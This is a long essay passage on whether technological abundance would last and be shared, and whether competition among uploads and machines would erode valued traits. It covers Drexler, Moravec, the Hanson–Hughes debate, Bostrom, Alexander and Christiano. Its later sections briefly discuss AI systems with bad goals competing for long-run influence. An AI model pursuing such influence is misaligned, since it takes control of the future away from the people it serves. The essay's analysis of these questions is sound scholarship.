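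Drexler was writing against *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used computer models to warn of coming shortages. Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, a review of a history of the period, describes two ways to avoid these shortages, which were to leave the planet or to use radically new technology on it. Drexler began with the first and later championed the second. He complained that the models left out invention. Mihajlo Mesarovic, who had built one such model, told a seminar in 1981 that his model did not allow for even one future breakthrough on the scale of cars or computers.

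Drexler wrote that people at the time used less than a ten-thousandth of the solar energy that strikes the Earth, and that the Sun gives off a billion times the power that reaches us. He also wrote that the asteroids hold enough material to build a thousand times the Earth's land area.

Yet Drexler writes in the same chapter that "Malthus was essentially right". He thought Malthus got the timing and details wrong because he did not foresee better farm equipment, crops and fertilizers. Drexler compared exponential growth with cubic growth, as Bostrom later did, and calculated that an unchecked population would overrun even the resources of space within one or two thousand years. His energy figures give a similar answer. The Sun's total energy output is ten trillion times human energy use in 1986, a difference of about 43 doublings. A population growing 2 per cent a year doubles 43 times in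 about 1,500 years. A population of uploads that doubled every month would take less than four years, if factories could keep up.

He also expected technology to stop improving, field by field, as engineers reached physical limits. He saw no end to progress only in art, mathematics and other pursuits whose standards keep changing. He concluded that most people who ever live will live with limits to growth. So in the founding text of technological abundance, he promised a very long boom but did not claim that it would last without some check on population.

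Drexler did not think that everyone would automatically share in this abundance. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of the 1991 book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, warns that affluence would not by itself end oppression, debt or war. Nanotechnology could spread wealth, but whether it did would depend on how people chose to use it.

### The Extropians and Moravec's pensioners

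The Extropians were less guarded. Max More, the philosopher who started the movement, saw "no shortage of resources to allow growth" in *The Extropian Principles* (1998). The first of his principles, "Perpetual Progress", includes expanding into the universe and "advancing without end". He gave three reasons for expecting enough resources: a good economic system rewards people for conserving scarce materials and finding substitutes, space holds far more energy and matter than the Earth does, and people who expect to live for centuries have more reason to look after things.

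The first reason has often held up in the past. When copper gets expensive, for example, people find ways to use glass fibre instead. But substituting one material for another does not remove a limit on total materials and energy. Long lives may well make people prudent, but a prudent majority with few descendants can still shrink to a small minority if another group multiplies.

Max More also opposed coercive central control and wanted society to reform its institutions piecemeal, by voluntary experiment. This is hard to reconcile with an enforced limit on copying, the obvious remedy if the population threatens to outgrow its resources. But he accepted the rule of law, so an Extropian could perhaps have supported a limit that applied equally to everyone.

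Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that their writings paid very little attention to how the new wealth would reach anyone else. He thought it was plausible, but wrong, to claim that unhindered technical development would help the poor more than governments could. The Extropians' lack of interest in the details made him wonder whether anyone took the claim seriously.

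The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed a way to distribute the wealth that robots would produce. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, one per decade, with the last matching human competence between 2030 and 2040. An owner could give such a machine an instruction as broad as "earn a living". Moravec told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that the government would tax companies and use the money to extend Social Security, the American state pension, to people whom automation had put out of work. As robots took over more jobs, the government would lower the retirement age, eventually to zero, so that everyone was retired. He made the same proposal to *Wired* magazine in 1995, according to Elon University's archive of old predictions.

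In *Robot* (1998) he added a division of territory. Ordinary humans would keep the Earth and live on the proceeds of robot industry. The "Exes", his name for the descendants of machines and of people who had given up their human form, would compete without restraint in space.

The plan is attractive because people need not win any competition to benefit from it. Rival robot firms would drive prices down and output up, and the tax would give everyone a share whether or not they had anything to sell. Its weakness is that it would cover only firms on Earth. Their rivals in space would neither pay the tax nor obey human law, so they would probably grow faster. Drexler had pointed out that the Earth can radiate only so much waste heat, which limits industry on its surface but not elsewhere. In time, the firms in space would become far more powerful than the firms supporting people on Earth.

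Elon University's archive quotes Moravec as saying that robot wars would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". This is a decent argument when two equals might fight while a third watches, but it offers humans much less protection, because a strong party that took the Earth from a weak one would waste little energy and leave little for a third party to take.

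This may not have troubled Moravec much. The Futurist (1999) quotes him calling intelligent machines "children of our minds", which would share our goals and values. Goertzel recounts a 1993 exchange in which Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that the social and economic consequences of robots were "largely irrelevant", because people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. Goertzel thought he was playing devil's advocate. Even so, someone who regards robots as humanity's heirs can be optimistic about the long run without expecting the pensions to last.

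### Could designers keep resources ahead of demand?

In his 1997 message, Sandberg offered an answer that did not depend on a border. He hoped for new virtual niches and for resources designed to grow faster than demand. His example came from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which uploads let their universe expand and adjust their own clocks so that computing power grows quickly from their point of view.

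An upload can make growth seem faster by running more slowly. Suppose computing power grows by 10 per cent a year. An upload running at normal speed sees it grow by 10 per cent in a year of its life. An upload running at a tenth of that speed lives through one year while ten pass outside, so in that year it sees computing power grow to 2.6 times its starting level.

This works as long as everybody slows down. An upload that stays at normal speed gets ten years of thinking and working for every year its neighbours get, and it can use up the new capacity before they notice it. So the designers would have to control clock speeds as well as hardware, and keep that control even after inhabitants arrived who wanted to change the rules.

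Virtual niches have a similar weakness. Two kinds of software may run in separate virtual worlds and still need the same memory chips and electricity. Sandberg mentioned that replicators could fill up memory and that attention might be scarce. Careful founders could do what he suggests, which is a reason to doubt that scarcity must return soon, but it remains an open question whether anyone could keep such an arrangement going against competition.

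### The Hanson–Hughes debate

Hughes did not dispute that uploads would make the world richer, but in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he called the future in Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" a "dismal, elitist utopia", in which a few successful uploads would rule an enormous population working for the price of its electricity and disk space. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and protested on an email list, where the two argued until April.

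Hanson and Hughes spent much of the time discussing what Hanson had meant. Hanson pointed out that he had predicted no ruling elite and had said nothing about unequal wealth among uploads. He had also advised taxing uploads instead of banning them. Hughes saw this advice as a grudging concession to angry voters. Hanson replied that he was trying to forecast, and that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest, then work out what various rules would change.

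That defence is mostly fair. But the 1994 paper also claimed that allowing uploads could make almost everyone better off, and Hughes distrusted this claim. He owned shares in mutual funds but did not expect to feel secure in a world where human work had lost its value and unaccountable elites controlled politics. He wanted a basic income, paid to everybody as a right. He also wanted governments to slow the transition, since he thought a very rapid one would be dangerous and undemocratic.

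Hanson argued that society could keep upload wages far above the cost of making an upload only by preventing the vast majority of possible uploads from existing. To stop selection as well, he said, a government would have to severely limit the number of copies made of each individual. Hughes first objected that safety laws, taxes and minimum wages also affect pay. He then accepted that such rules would reduce the number of uploads, much as compulsory schooling turned children from a source of labour into an expensive luxury.

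He was content with that result because he thought people who might exist have no rights. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives is bad, though other considerations might outweigh it. By this point they agreed about most of the economics but disagreed about the value of uploads that nobody would make.

Hughes suggested a law requiring every upload to keep at least 30 per cent of its processor time for its own enrichment, an idea that deserved more attention than it got. The law would make an hour of upload labour about 43 per cent more expensive, because employers would have to pay for ten hours of running time to get seven hours of work. Investors would still make copies until wages fell to the cost of running an upload, but that cost would now cover leisure as well as work. The law would set a minimum standard of living for uploads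 without requiring anyone to decide how many there should be.

#### Who are the poor?

Hanson asked three times whom Hughes wanted to take from and whom he wanted to give to. "Rich to Poor will do nicely", Hughes answered, adding that equality does not depend on who deserves it. Hughes was right that people need not earn a claim to help through good conduct, but Hanson's difficulty was mainly with measurement.

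Suppose a human has 20,000 a year and needs 15,000 to survive, while each of a million copies of one upload has 2 a year and needs 1. (Hanson used similar figures for the cost of running an upload.)

| Way of counting | Human | Copied upload | Who is poorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 20,000 | 2 | The upload |
| Income as a multiple of survival cost | 1.3 | 2 | The human |
| Income of everyone with the same original | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | The human |

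A tax meant to move money from rich to poor would move it in opposite directions depending on which row the law followed. Hanson added that an upload the law prevents from existing has no income, so on one view it is the poorest of all. He also noted that some people would hold it against the human if she could cut her living costs by becoming an upload but refused.

When pressed, he leaned towards treating copies as separate people, since they would soon grow apart, and towards giving less weight to the higher costs of humans who turned down conversion. He did not think anyone should be very confident about this. Hughes admitted that the standing of copies was a serious problem and wondered about a parliament with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, but he never said which row he would use.

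#### Enforcing a high wage

Their other main dispute was over evasion. Hanson imagined that running an upload costs $1 a year and that the law sets the wage at $100. Suppose an upload wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Paying legal wages would cost $1,000,000 a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or work out how many workers each product must have required. They would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone". Hanson guessed that regulation could raise upload wages at most about tenfold, say from $1 to $10 a year.

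Hughes thought that detection would get cheaper. He had received only two tickets in ten years despite breaking the speed limit every day on the way to work, but a tracker in each car could catch every offence. Voters would then have to decide whether they wanted the limit enforced. His argument is a good reply to the claim that enforcement is impossible, and it weakens the tenfold ceiling that Hanson offered without a calculation. However, it does not address countries that refuse to take part. Hanson said that the rules would therefore require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

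In an invited comment, the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed changing the environment instead of policing it. He compared Hanson's world to the early sea, where simple creatures spawned in huge numbers. On land, where life was more complicated, parents who put great effort into a few offspring sometimes did better. Brin suggested that if the owners of the computers made the virtual world more like land, its inhabitants might find it worthwhile to raise children slowly. But uploads can copy adults, so a lineage could put great effort into raising one excellent child and then make a million copies of her once she had grown up.

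#### What the closing statements left open

In his closing statement, Hanson said everything depended on the details. People dislike income differences between families in the same country, but they mind the larger differences between countries much less and unequal success in sport hardly at all. He saw no simple way to extend these uneven attitudes to a world of uploads and their copies. Hughes accepted that Hanson's purpose had been mainly academic, though he remained sceptical of an essay that left out so much of what democracies might do. He recommended Bostrom's 2004 paper as a better model because it looked for remedies, but he doubted the public would welcome the world authority Bostrom had in mind.

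Neither man answered the question that mattered most to the other. Hughes did not say how many copies he would allow, or how the law should count them. Early on, he had asked Hanson whether everyone in rich and poor countries would receive shares in mutual funds, and said he would welcome this. Hanson never addressed the idea, although his claim that almost everyone could gain depends on people having an asset like this before their wages fall.

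### When a guaranteed income holds

Abundance for each person can last only if output grows at least as fast as the number of people who share it, and if those who can no longer earn have a claim on that output that others continue to honour.

Simple division explains the first requirement. If a government raises R a year and shares it equally among N claimants, each receives R/N. Suppose a country of a million people starts by paying everyone 40,000 a year, and automation doubles its revenue every year, which is far faster than any economy has grown. One citizen becomes an upload, and her lineage doubles every three months. Every copy is a citizen with a full claim. The last column shows the payment if the law instead limits growth in the total number of claimants to 50% a year.

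| Year | Copies of one citizen | Payment with free copying | Payment with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 601,000 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 625,000 | 169,000 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 144,000 | 225,000 |
| 7 | 268,435,456 | 19,000 | 300,000 |
| 8 | 4,294,967,296 | 2,400 | 400,000 |

The scheme without a cap looks very successful for five years. In the fifth year it pays almost four times as much as the capped scheme, whose quota has let in more claimants by then, so a politician who proposed a cap would seem to be asking for a pointless sacrifice. A year later the copies outnumber everyone else by nearly 17 to 1, and if each copy has a vote, it is too late to pass a cap.

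The table leaves out the taxes that the copies would pay. But adding a citizen raises the average payment only if she contributes more than that payment, and a worker whose wage barely covers her hardware can't. The table also assumes that revenue doubles for eight years, and Drexler's limits imply that no such growth can last. When revenue growth slows, the quota has to slow with it. Once output stops growing, the number of full claims must stop growing too, or the payment falls.

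A government could stop copies from diluting its payments to the original citizens by paying the copies nothing. The original citizens would then stay rich, on paper, whatever the copies did. But they would be living on taxes from workers far poorer than themselves, and Hanson remarked during the debate that a tax on uploads would look like a transfer from poor to rich to anyone who measured income per copy. The original citizens would also need to meet the second requirement, a secure claim to the money, which a small minority of rich pensioners may find hard to guarantee.

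### Who would own the machines?

A person may have a claim to a share of the wealth because she owns something or because a law entitles her to a payment. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect most people to prosper after wages collapse because they will have income from investments and other sources. How much investments help someone who can't earn a wage depends heavily on how much she starts with.

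Suppose that investments yield 10 per cent a year and a decent life costs 20,000 a year. A person with 210,000 earns 21,000, spends 20,000, and has about 374,000 after thirty years. A person with 190,000 earns 19,000 and must sell some of her capital every year, so she has nothing left by the thirty-second year. A billionaire who reinvests nearly all her income has more than 17 billion after thirty years. The first two people would have had similar lives if they had wages, but without them a small difference in starting capital decides which of them ends up destitute. Cheaper goods would lower the cost of a decent life and save many people near the threshold from destitution, while more expensive land would raise that cost.

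The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered the top end of this range in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate unless governments redistribute it. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so wages rose as capital accumulated and labour became relatively scarce. When machines can do the work on their own, this check on inequality disappears, and those who save the largest share of their income grow steadily richer than everyone else. They favour steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated between countries so that capital does not move to avoid them. Fortunes also break up when heirs spend, divide or badly invest them, and it isn't clear how far careful AI advisers would prevent this.

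A tax depends on a government that wants to collect it for the public's benefit. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare governments after full automation to states that live on oil. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and that reason weakens if its revenue comes from oil wells or data centres instead. Norway avoided being corrupted by oil money, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. If this argument is right, the best time for people to secure a claim on the wealth is while they can still put pressure on governments and employers by withholding their labour.

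Most people would be at a further disadvantage because of where they live. Moravec's tax would fall on robot companies wherever they were, so people in countries without any would depend on the generosity of foreign taxpayers. When Blair asked him about the Third World, Moravec answered that a lack of skills currently kept it out. Robots might remove that obstacle by supplying skilled labour, but a country would still need the money to buy them. Hughes had urged Hanson to consider the future from the position of people who live on a few dollars a day, who are also the least likely to own shares.

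In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumed that these problems had been solved. Twenty years after warning that freely copied uploads would bankrupt any welfare state, he supposed that technology had matured and politics had gone well, and asked what people would then do with themselves. Machines would do all the paid work, and they would also remove the reason for many leisure activities. There is little point in exercising if a pill keeps you fit, or in practising the piano if a device can install the skill. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would do better with their children. Bostrom thinks that much of value would survive, including pleasure, beauty and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also give themselves purposes by setting challenges with rules against shortcuts, or by keeping up traditions that only count if a human being takes part.

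Almost everything on that list takes time or resources and earns nothing. People with secure claims in a population of limited size could keep these things indefinitely. If copying were unrestricted, they would be frills in Hanson's sense, and lineages that did without them would have more resources for making copies.

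## Whether the traits that win are the traits people value

Losing frills would matter much less if the traits that help a lineage multiply were also the traits people value. A society of hard-working copies might need friendship, curiosity and humor, and then competition would preserve them. Bostrom's 2004 paper is the best-known case for doubting this. He writes that we have no strong reason for or against expecting competition to strip life of its value by default, and he wants to replace confidence with agnosticism. Some writers who took up his scenarios were much less cautious.

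### Past progress as evidence

Bostrom argues against what he calls the "Panglossian view", that we can trust evolution of one kind or another to keep improving things. The name comes from Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thought everything was for the best. The view is based on how life began as simple replicators and went on to produce minds, language and reason, and how culture and technology then brought longer lives and greater wealth.

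One of his replies is that an observation selection effect filters the record, because only planets that produced observers have anyone on them to look back. Imagine that life dies out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it starts. The inhabitants of the one remaining planet will see an unbroken rise from microbes to philosophers. If life had succeeded on all 1,000 planets, the inhabitants of each would see the same thing, so the record can't tell them which of the two worlds they live in. (Some philosophers think that our existence is itself evidence for the world with more observers, but this is disputed.)

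The filter explains away only part of the record of progress. People were able to wonder about their origins long before vaccines or modern wages, so not every observer was bound to see recent progress. Bostrom's only reply about recent progress is the simpler one that a trend can be reliable for a long time and still end when conditions change. His two scenarios describe how the trend might end while technology and intelligence continue to advance.

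### Minds in parts and work without play

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules that can work with modules from other minds. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts instead of knowing arithmetic, a language module to put her thoughts into words, and even an "executive" module to read her goals and run her affairs. Designers standardize the modules because those that fit a common standard can work with more partners and earn more. Some uploads still do things for themselves, but they are less efficient and fall behind. Each purchase is sensible for the upload who makes it, but the eventual result could be a sophisticated economy with nobody conscious in it.

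How far this would go depends on what it costs to deal with an outside supplier. Bostrom refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms do some work themselves, rather than buy every service on the market, because finding, bargaining with and checking suppliers is expensive. Suppose an upload could do a job in her own head for 100, and an outside module charges 80. She will outsource the job if explaining it and checking the answer costs her 10, but not if it costs 30. Arithmetic is easy to explain, but she may have to tell the module half of what she knows before it can work out why an old friend has gone quiet.

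So some abilities might stay bundled, and Bostrom accepts that the most efficient bundles could be roughly the size of a human mind. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human minds suit the constraints of neurons, and computers have different ones. Even a bundle of that size might not be conscious.

Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* adopts the same scenario without the caution. It compares future people with the RNA in another of Spiegelman's experiments. Spiegelman kept moving the strands to fresh dishes of raw material, and after 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because the strands that copied fastest had lost everything they didn't need for copying. Sotala thinks technology will loosen the constraints that keep us human, such as having separate minds and being unable to rewrite our own desires. He expects humanity to vanish,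 possibly within his lifetime.

The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The RNA could lose nearly everything because Spiegelman supplied whatever it needed. Competitors in an economy have to find customers, solve new problems and defend themselves, so they would keep whatever helped them do that. One of Sotala's readers mentioned Tierra, a computer simulation in which self-copying programs also shrank, and remarked that the programs had nothing to do but reproduce. The RNA result is good evidence that selection removes abilities that are useless in a given environment, but we would still need to know which abilities will be useless in the future.

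In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", beings remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy love, sport, art and philosophy partly because the inclination towards them helped their ancestors. In future, though, the fittest way of life may be ceaseless dull work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom calls those who stay conscious and keep up activities they value for their own sake *eudaemonic agents*.

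Endless conscious drudgery looks less likely than the loss of consciousness altogether, provided that an efficient mind can do without consciousness. Dull, repetitive work is the easiest kind to hand over to a simple program, so conscious workers doing it would probably lose their jobs to programs that aren't conscious. If conscious workers survive in a very competitive economy, it will more likely be because some work needs a flexible mind, and that work may be less dreary.

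### Does experience cost efficiency?

Bostrom announced his paper on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the singularity, and members soon began arguing about whether the traits that win would be the ones people value. Jeff Medina thought there was nothing to gain by removing "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. He pointed out that colour-blind people do not outcompete those who see colour. He also doubted that anyone could remove experience from a mind intelligent enough to reflect on itself.

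Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, took the opposite side. He regarded human subjectivity as the product of poor self-knowledge and irrational mental shortcuts that evolved because they were useful. He thought a mind that weighed evidence correctly and could inspect all its own workings would be substantially, perhaps massively, more efficient on the same hardware. He took some comfort in thinking that minds could be improved enormously without removing their subjectivity, even if they never quite caught up with minds that lacked it.

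Neither argument settles much. Medina's colour-blind people lack information as well as an experience, and a machine could sort red from green without feeling anything. Wilson did not estimate the size of the disadvantage, and most of his conclusion follows from his definition of subjectivity as a collection of errors. Someone else could describe his perfectly self-aware reasoner as more conscious than we are. The question is still open two decades later. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the possibility that any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and the world is conscious to some degree, in which case selection for intelligence would also produce consciousness.

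Another member, Sebastian Hagen, argued that inefficiency might not matter, because two civilisations are unlikely to reach superintelligence at nearly the same time. He thought the first to reach it would have an overwhelming lead even if it spent resources on enjoying itself. Wilson replied that the dangerous rivals are agents inside a single civilisation, who start at about the same time and compete for the same resources.

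Hagen then offered himself as an example of such a rival, saying that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Wilson was appalled, and asked whether Hagen meant he would stop wanting leisure or replace the whole way his mind worked, which might end his experience. Wilson also asked why most people should care about the lost efficiency. If something had already dealt with the competition, he argued, being less efficient would only make things take longer, and "what's the hurry?"

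### Could play survive as advertising?

People's present habits don't reliably show what evolution rewards, because their wishes no longer match their reproductive interests, as Bostrom's remark about sperm banks implied. He calls this evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stood still, people might evolve to want descendants for their own sake or to dislike contraception instinctively, or cultures that encourage large families might spread before genes had time to change. He cites figures in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent more reproductive success than women of other religions, and university-educated women 35 per cent less than women with under seven years of schooling. Such differences don't always last. Italy and Spain, both traditionally Catholic, now have some of the lowest birth rates in Europe.

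Disequilibrium does not explain why people dance, joke and throw parties, because our distant ancestors did many of the same things in the environment that shaped them. A common explanation is costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health.

A signal of this kind works when faking it takes more resources than sending it honestly. Suppose a display uses 10 units of a strong individual's resources and 30 of a weak one's, and anyone who makes it gains allies worth 20. The strong individual gains 10 overall and the weak one would lose 10, so only the strong make the display. If future agents also have qualities that rivals and partners can't observe directly, they might go on writing poetry to prove them. Bostrom can't rule this out, but he has three answers.

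He says first that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. This is true, but people also aim many displays at allies, customers and enemies. The passage he quotes to introduce the subject mentions road systems and the Moon landings, which were not attempts to attract mates.

His better answer is that advanced agents could prove their qualities using fewer resources. Banks already rely more on statements and ownership certificates than on a borrower's suit or watch when they lend money. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its abilities for a fee. If an audit costs the strong individual 1 and the weak one can't pass it, the strong individual gains 19 instead of 10, and selection will favour those who hire the auditor instead of dancing. Displays would survive only where an audit was impossible or buyers didn't trust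 the auditor.

Finally, Bostrom notes that signals that use up a lot of resources need not have any value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed much of their own wealth, and gang violence can be a signal too. Even if future agents keep signalling, their signals might be ones people would not value, more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

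These answers show that we can't count on signalling to preserve play. But play may have other uses. Young animals learn by playing, and people who tinker without a purpose sometimes make discoveries that a strict timetable would have prevented. An economy that depends on invention could have room for some kinds of play, though perhaps only as much as is profitable.

### Two ways to be outcompeted

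Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted." The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out. Or, like the slow bacteria in Lewontin's broth, they might survive while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

He doubts that they could keep their property forever against much stronger neighbours. Strict property rights might confine the damage to resources not yet owned, but the efficient agents would reach most of those first. He considers even this milder outcome a disaster, because the resources could have supported better lives. Someone who cares more about whether good lives continue than about how many there are will see a much bigger difference between extinction and a shrinking share than he does.

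### Why has competition not consumed everything already?

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought these worries to a much larger audience. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, named the problem after an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. He described "multipolar traps", in which many parties compete for one thing and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must do the same to keep their places, as in a Red Queen race.

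Suppose a hundred newspapers each keep a fifth of their staff on slow investigations that win no readers. One paper sacks its investigators and cuts its price, and it gains readers until the others do the same. The papers then have their old market shares but no investigators, which all the editors may regret.

If traps like this are so common, it is surprising how much of value still exists. Alexander gives four reasons:

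- Excess resources: when there is plenty to go round, competitors can afford to waste some of it. He thinks that we live in such a period and that it is temporary.
- Physical limits: the ruthless option sometimes doesn't work, because workers need rest and food to be productive.
- Competition for what people want: firms need customers and politicians need votes, so they often win by providing something good.
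- Coordination: laws, agreements and customs can forbid the sacrifice.

He expects technology to weaken most of these. Easily made copies could use up the surplus, machines don't need rest, and a firm that learns to manipulate its customers no longer has to please them. Coordination is the exception, since better technology might also make agreements easier to enforce.

Some of the reasons are stronger than others. Alexander illustrates physical limits with slavery, arguing that an owner gets more work by treating slaves relatively well. But slavery in the American South was both brutal and, according to most economic historians, profitable, so physical limits can still allow a great deal of cruelty. The point about customers is much better and explains a large part of why competitive economies are pleasant places to live, but it holds only as long as people with decent wishes have the money.

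*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and that his results change if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the newspaper case, a few readers willing to pay slightly more for investigations could keep some investigators employed. That is a good answer for a fixed population with fixed motives. But if the population is changing, the remaining 5 per cent of concern for others may not last, since people who spend nothing on others may have more left to spend on growth.

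Most real competition is also far from perfect. Customers stay with a bank out of habit, kingdoms stop expanding before they collapse, and firms survive for decades with obvious inefficiencies. Alexander concedes that imperfect competition would destroy most, but not all, of the potential value. Over a very long time it can still do a lot of damage, and how much depends on how far having values puts a competitor at a disadvantage.

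### What values cost

Two groups start out equally rich. One reinvests everything it earns, and its wealth grows by a rate g each year. The other spends a share s of that growth on ends that bring in nothing, such as cathedrals, long conversations or looking after the weak. With continuous growth, the spending group's wealth as a fraction of its rivals' after t years is

e^(−sgt),

which falls by half every (ln 2)/(sg) years. At 3 per cent growth, with a tenth of the growth spent, that is about 230 years. The same formula covers an economy that doubles every month, as Hanson imagined for ems.

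| Share of growth spent | Time to halve, rivals growing 3% a year | Time to halve, rivals doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,310 years | 100 months |
| 10% | 231 years | 10 months |
| 50% | 46 years | 2 months |

However fast the economy grows, a group that spends a tenth of its returns doubles its wealth nine times while its rivals double theirs ten times. After 231 years of 3 per cent growth, the rivals are 1,024 times richer than when they started. The spending group is 512 times richer, so it would be strange to call its members victims.

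The spending group loses out on things whose supply is fixed. Suppose the two groups divide a fixed stock of land in proportion to their wealth. The spending group starts with half the land, has a third after 231 years, and has about 5 per cent after a thousand. As in Barnett's argument about wages, people can have more and more manufactured goods while they lose the land they live on. They would lose influence over governments in the same way if wealth could buy it.

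Several things could slow or stop the decline. The share s covers only what Hanson calls frills, so it leaves out much spending on schools, health and a reputation for honesty. A slightly higher return can also make up for spending on frills. If the spending group earns 3.33 per cent on its wealth while its rivals earn 3, it can spend a tenth of that income indefinitely and still keep up. Over a few centuries, wars, taxes and foolish heirs would probably matter more than a growth gap of 0.3 percentage points. Over many thousands of years, a persistent gap could matter more than luck, although the group would have to keep the same habits throughout.

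Limits to growth also limit the loss. On Drexler's figures, human energy use could double about 43 times before it equalled the Sun's output. If wealth kept pace with energy, a group that spent a tenth of its growth would miss 4.3 of those doublings and end with about a twentieth of its rivals' wealth. That is a large loss, but a twentieth of that wealth could support far more good lives than have ever existed. Once growth ended, the group would fall no further behind unless its rivals began taking what it had left.

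### Waiting to spend

The spending group in the example could instead have reinvested everything and built its cathedrals later. After 231 years, it would be 1,024 times richer, like its rivals. It could then spend half its wealth on cathedrals and still have as much left as if it had been spending all along.

*Why might the future be good?*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), argues that a world is good mainly because people deliberately try to make it good, and that altruistic values will probably gain influence. Mati_Roy (2020) asked an online forum *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?* A reader answered with Christiano's claim that natural selection favours patience, which Hanson had also predicted for uploads. On this view, the people with the most influence in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then, and narrow concern for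 one's own future will die out.

His later version of the argument borrows an idea from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use that strategy herself, since an extra mark never hurts. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to AI systems with bad goals. The assumption is that for any plan such a system could follow to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could follow a matching plan and gain about as much. He meant "flexible influence", which its owner can later use for almost anything.

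If this is right, it is a powerful reply to Bostrom, because selection acts on what agents do. An agent saving up for music and an agent saving up for paperclips both build factories, hire guards and avoid waste, so neither outcompetes the other. The traits that win are then patience and competence, which people with good values can also have.

Patient altruists could compete by saving now and spending later, but that is little comfort to anyone who wants good lives to be lived in the meantime. While the race lasts, the altruists, or at least their machines, have to behave like the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" agents. The strategy also works only if holders of wealth can eventually stop growing safely, perhaps because a treaty protects them or because defence has come to require few resources. Otherwise, a group that starts to spend falls behind rivals that are still growing, and a group that never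 starts has saved for nothing.

Patient people are also not necessarily kind. A fanatic who wants to cover the planet with monuments to himself can save as carefully as a philanthropist. *Should we expect the future to be good* breaks Christiano's 2013 argument into three premises and a conclusion. It expresses doubt that people with our values will gain an unusual share of influence, even without fanatics, and that they would succeed in making the future go well if they gained it.

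Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a great deal about AI, raised further objections in the comments on the 2019 post. He argued that flexible influence may not get us what we want if time matters. Christiano had suggested that people who care less about the long run than AI systems do would lose ground only once. Dai thought this too glib, because if people would on reflection wish they had cared more, a single loss might deprive them of much of the future's potential value. He added that humans can't copy a strategy they can't understand.

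Christiano also worried about people who neglect the long-run future, or who hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He thought the difficulty of understanding strategies was easier to solve, because an owner doesn't need to understand the details if she can tell a trustworthy assistant to make money and keep her in control of it. Dai replied that Christiano had elsewhere described assistants that follow much narrower instructions, such as arranging a meeting, and seemed to rely on the narrow kind for safety and the broad kind for competitiveness. Christiano said he had always meant what people would want on reflection, but several readers remained confused.

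### When strategies cannot be copied

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith tries to find out which part of the worry still holds. He sets aside whether humans can compete as workers, since he is confident that eventually they can't. But human values need not lose as a result. When a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard's work serves her values. Machines could similarly do all the competing on behalf of people who can't compete themselves.

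He also sets aside the fact that it can be harder to get an AI system to aim at something good than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. That is an engineering problem, and he asks what would remain if engineers solved it.

He then distinguishes two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one. In the first, which includes arms races and the newspaper example, all the competitors would welcome a treaty, however hard it is to arrange. In the second, one competitor's values give it an advantage that the others can't copy without betraying their own values. A treaty won't help if that competitor likes things as they are.

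Carlsmith's main example is the *locust*, a value system that pursues growth and power for their own sake. A paperclip maker wants resources to make paperclips, so it won't destroy them for a slight gain in speed, whereas Carlsmith's locust burns up a whole galaxy to reach the next one a little sooner. If such a trade raised the locust's growth rate from just 3 per cent to 3.03 per cent a year, everyone else's wealth relative to the locust's would halve about every 2,300 years. Carlsmith leaves open the empirical question of whether wasteful speed really brings an advantage.

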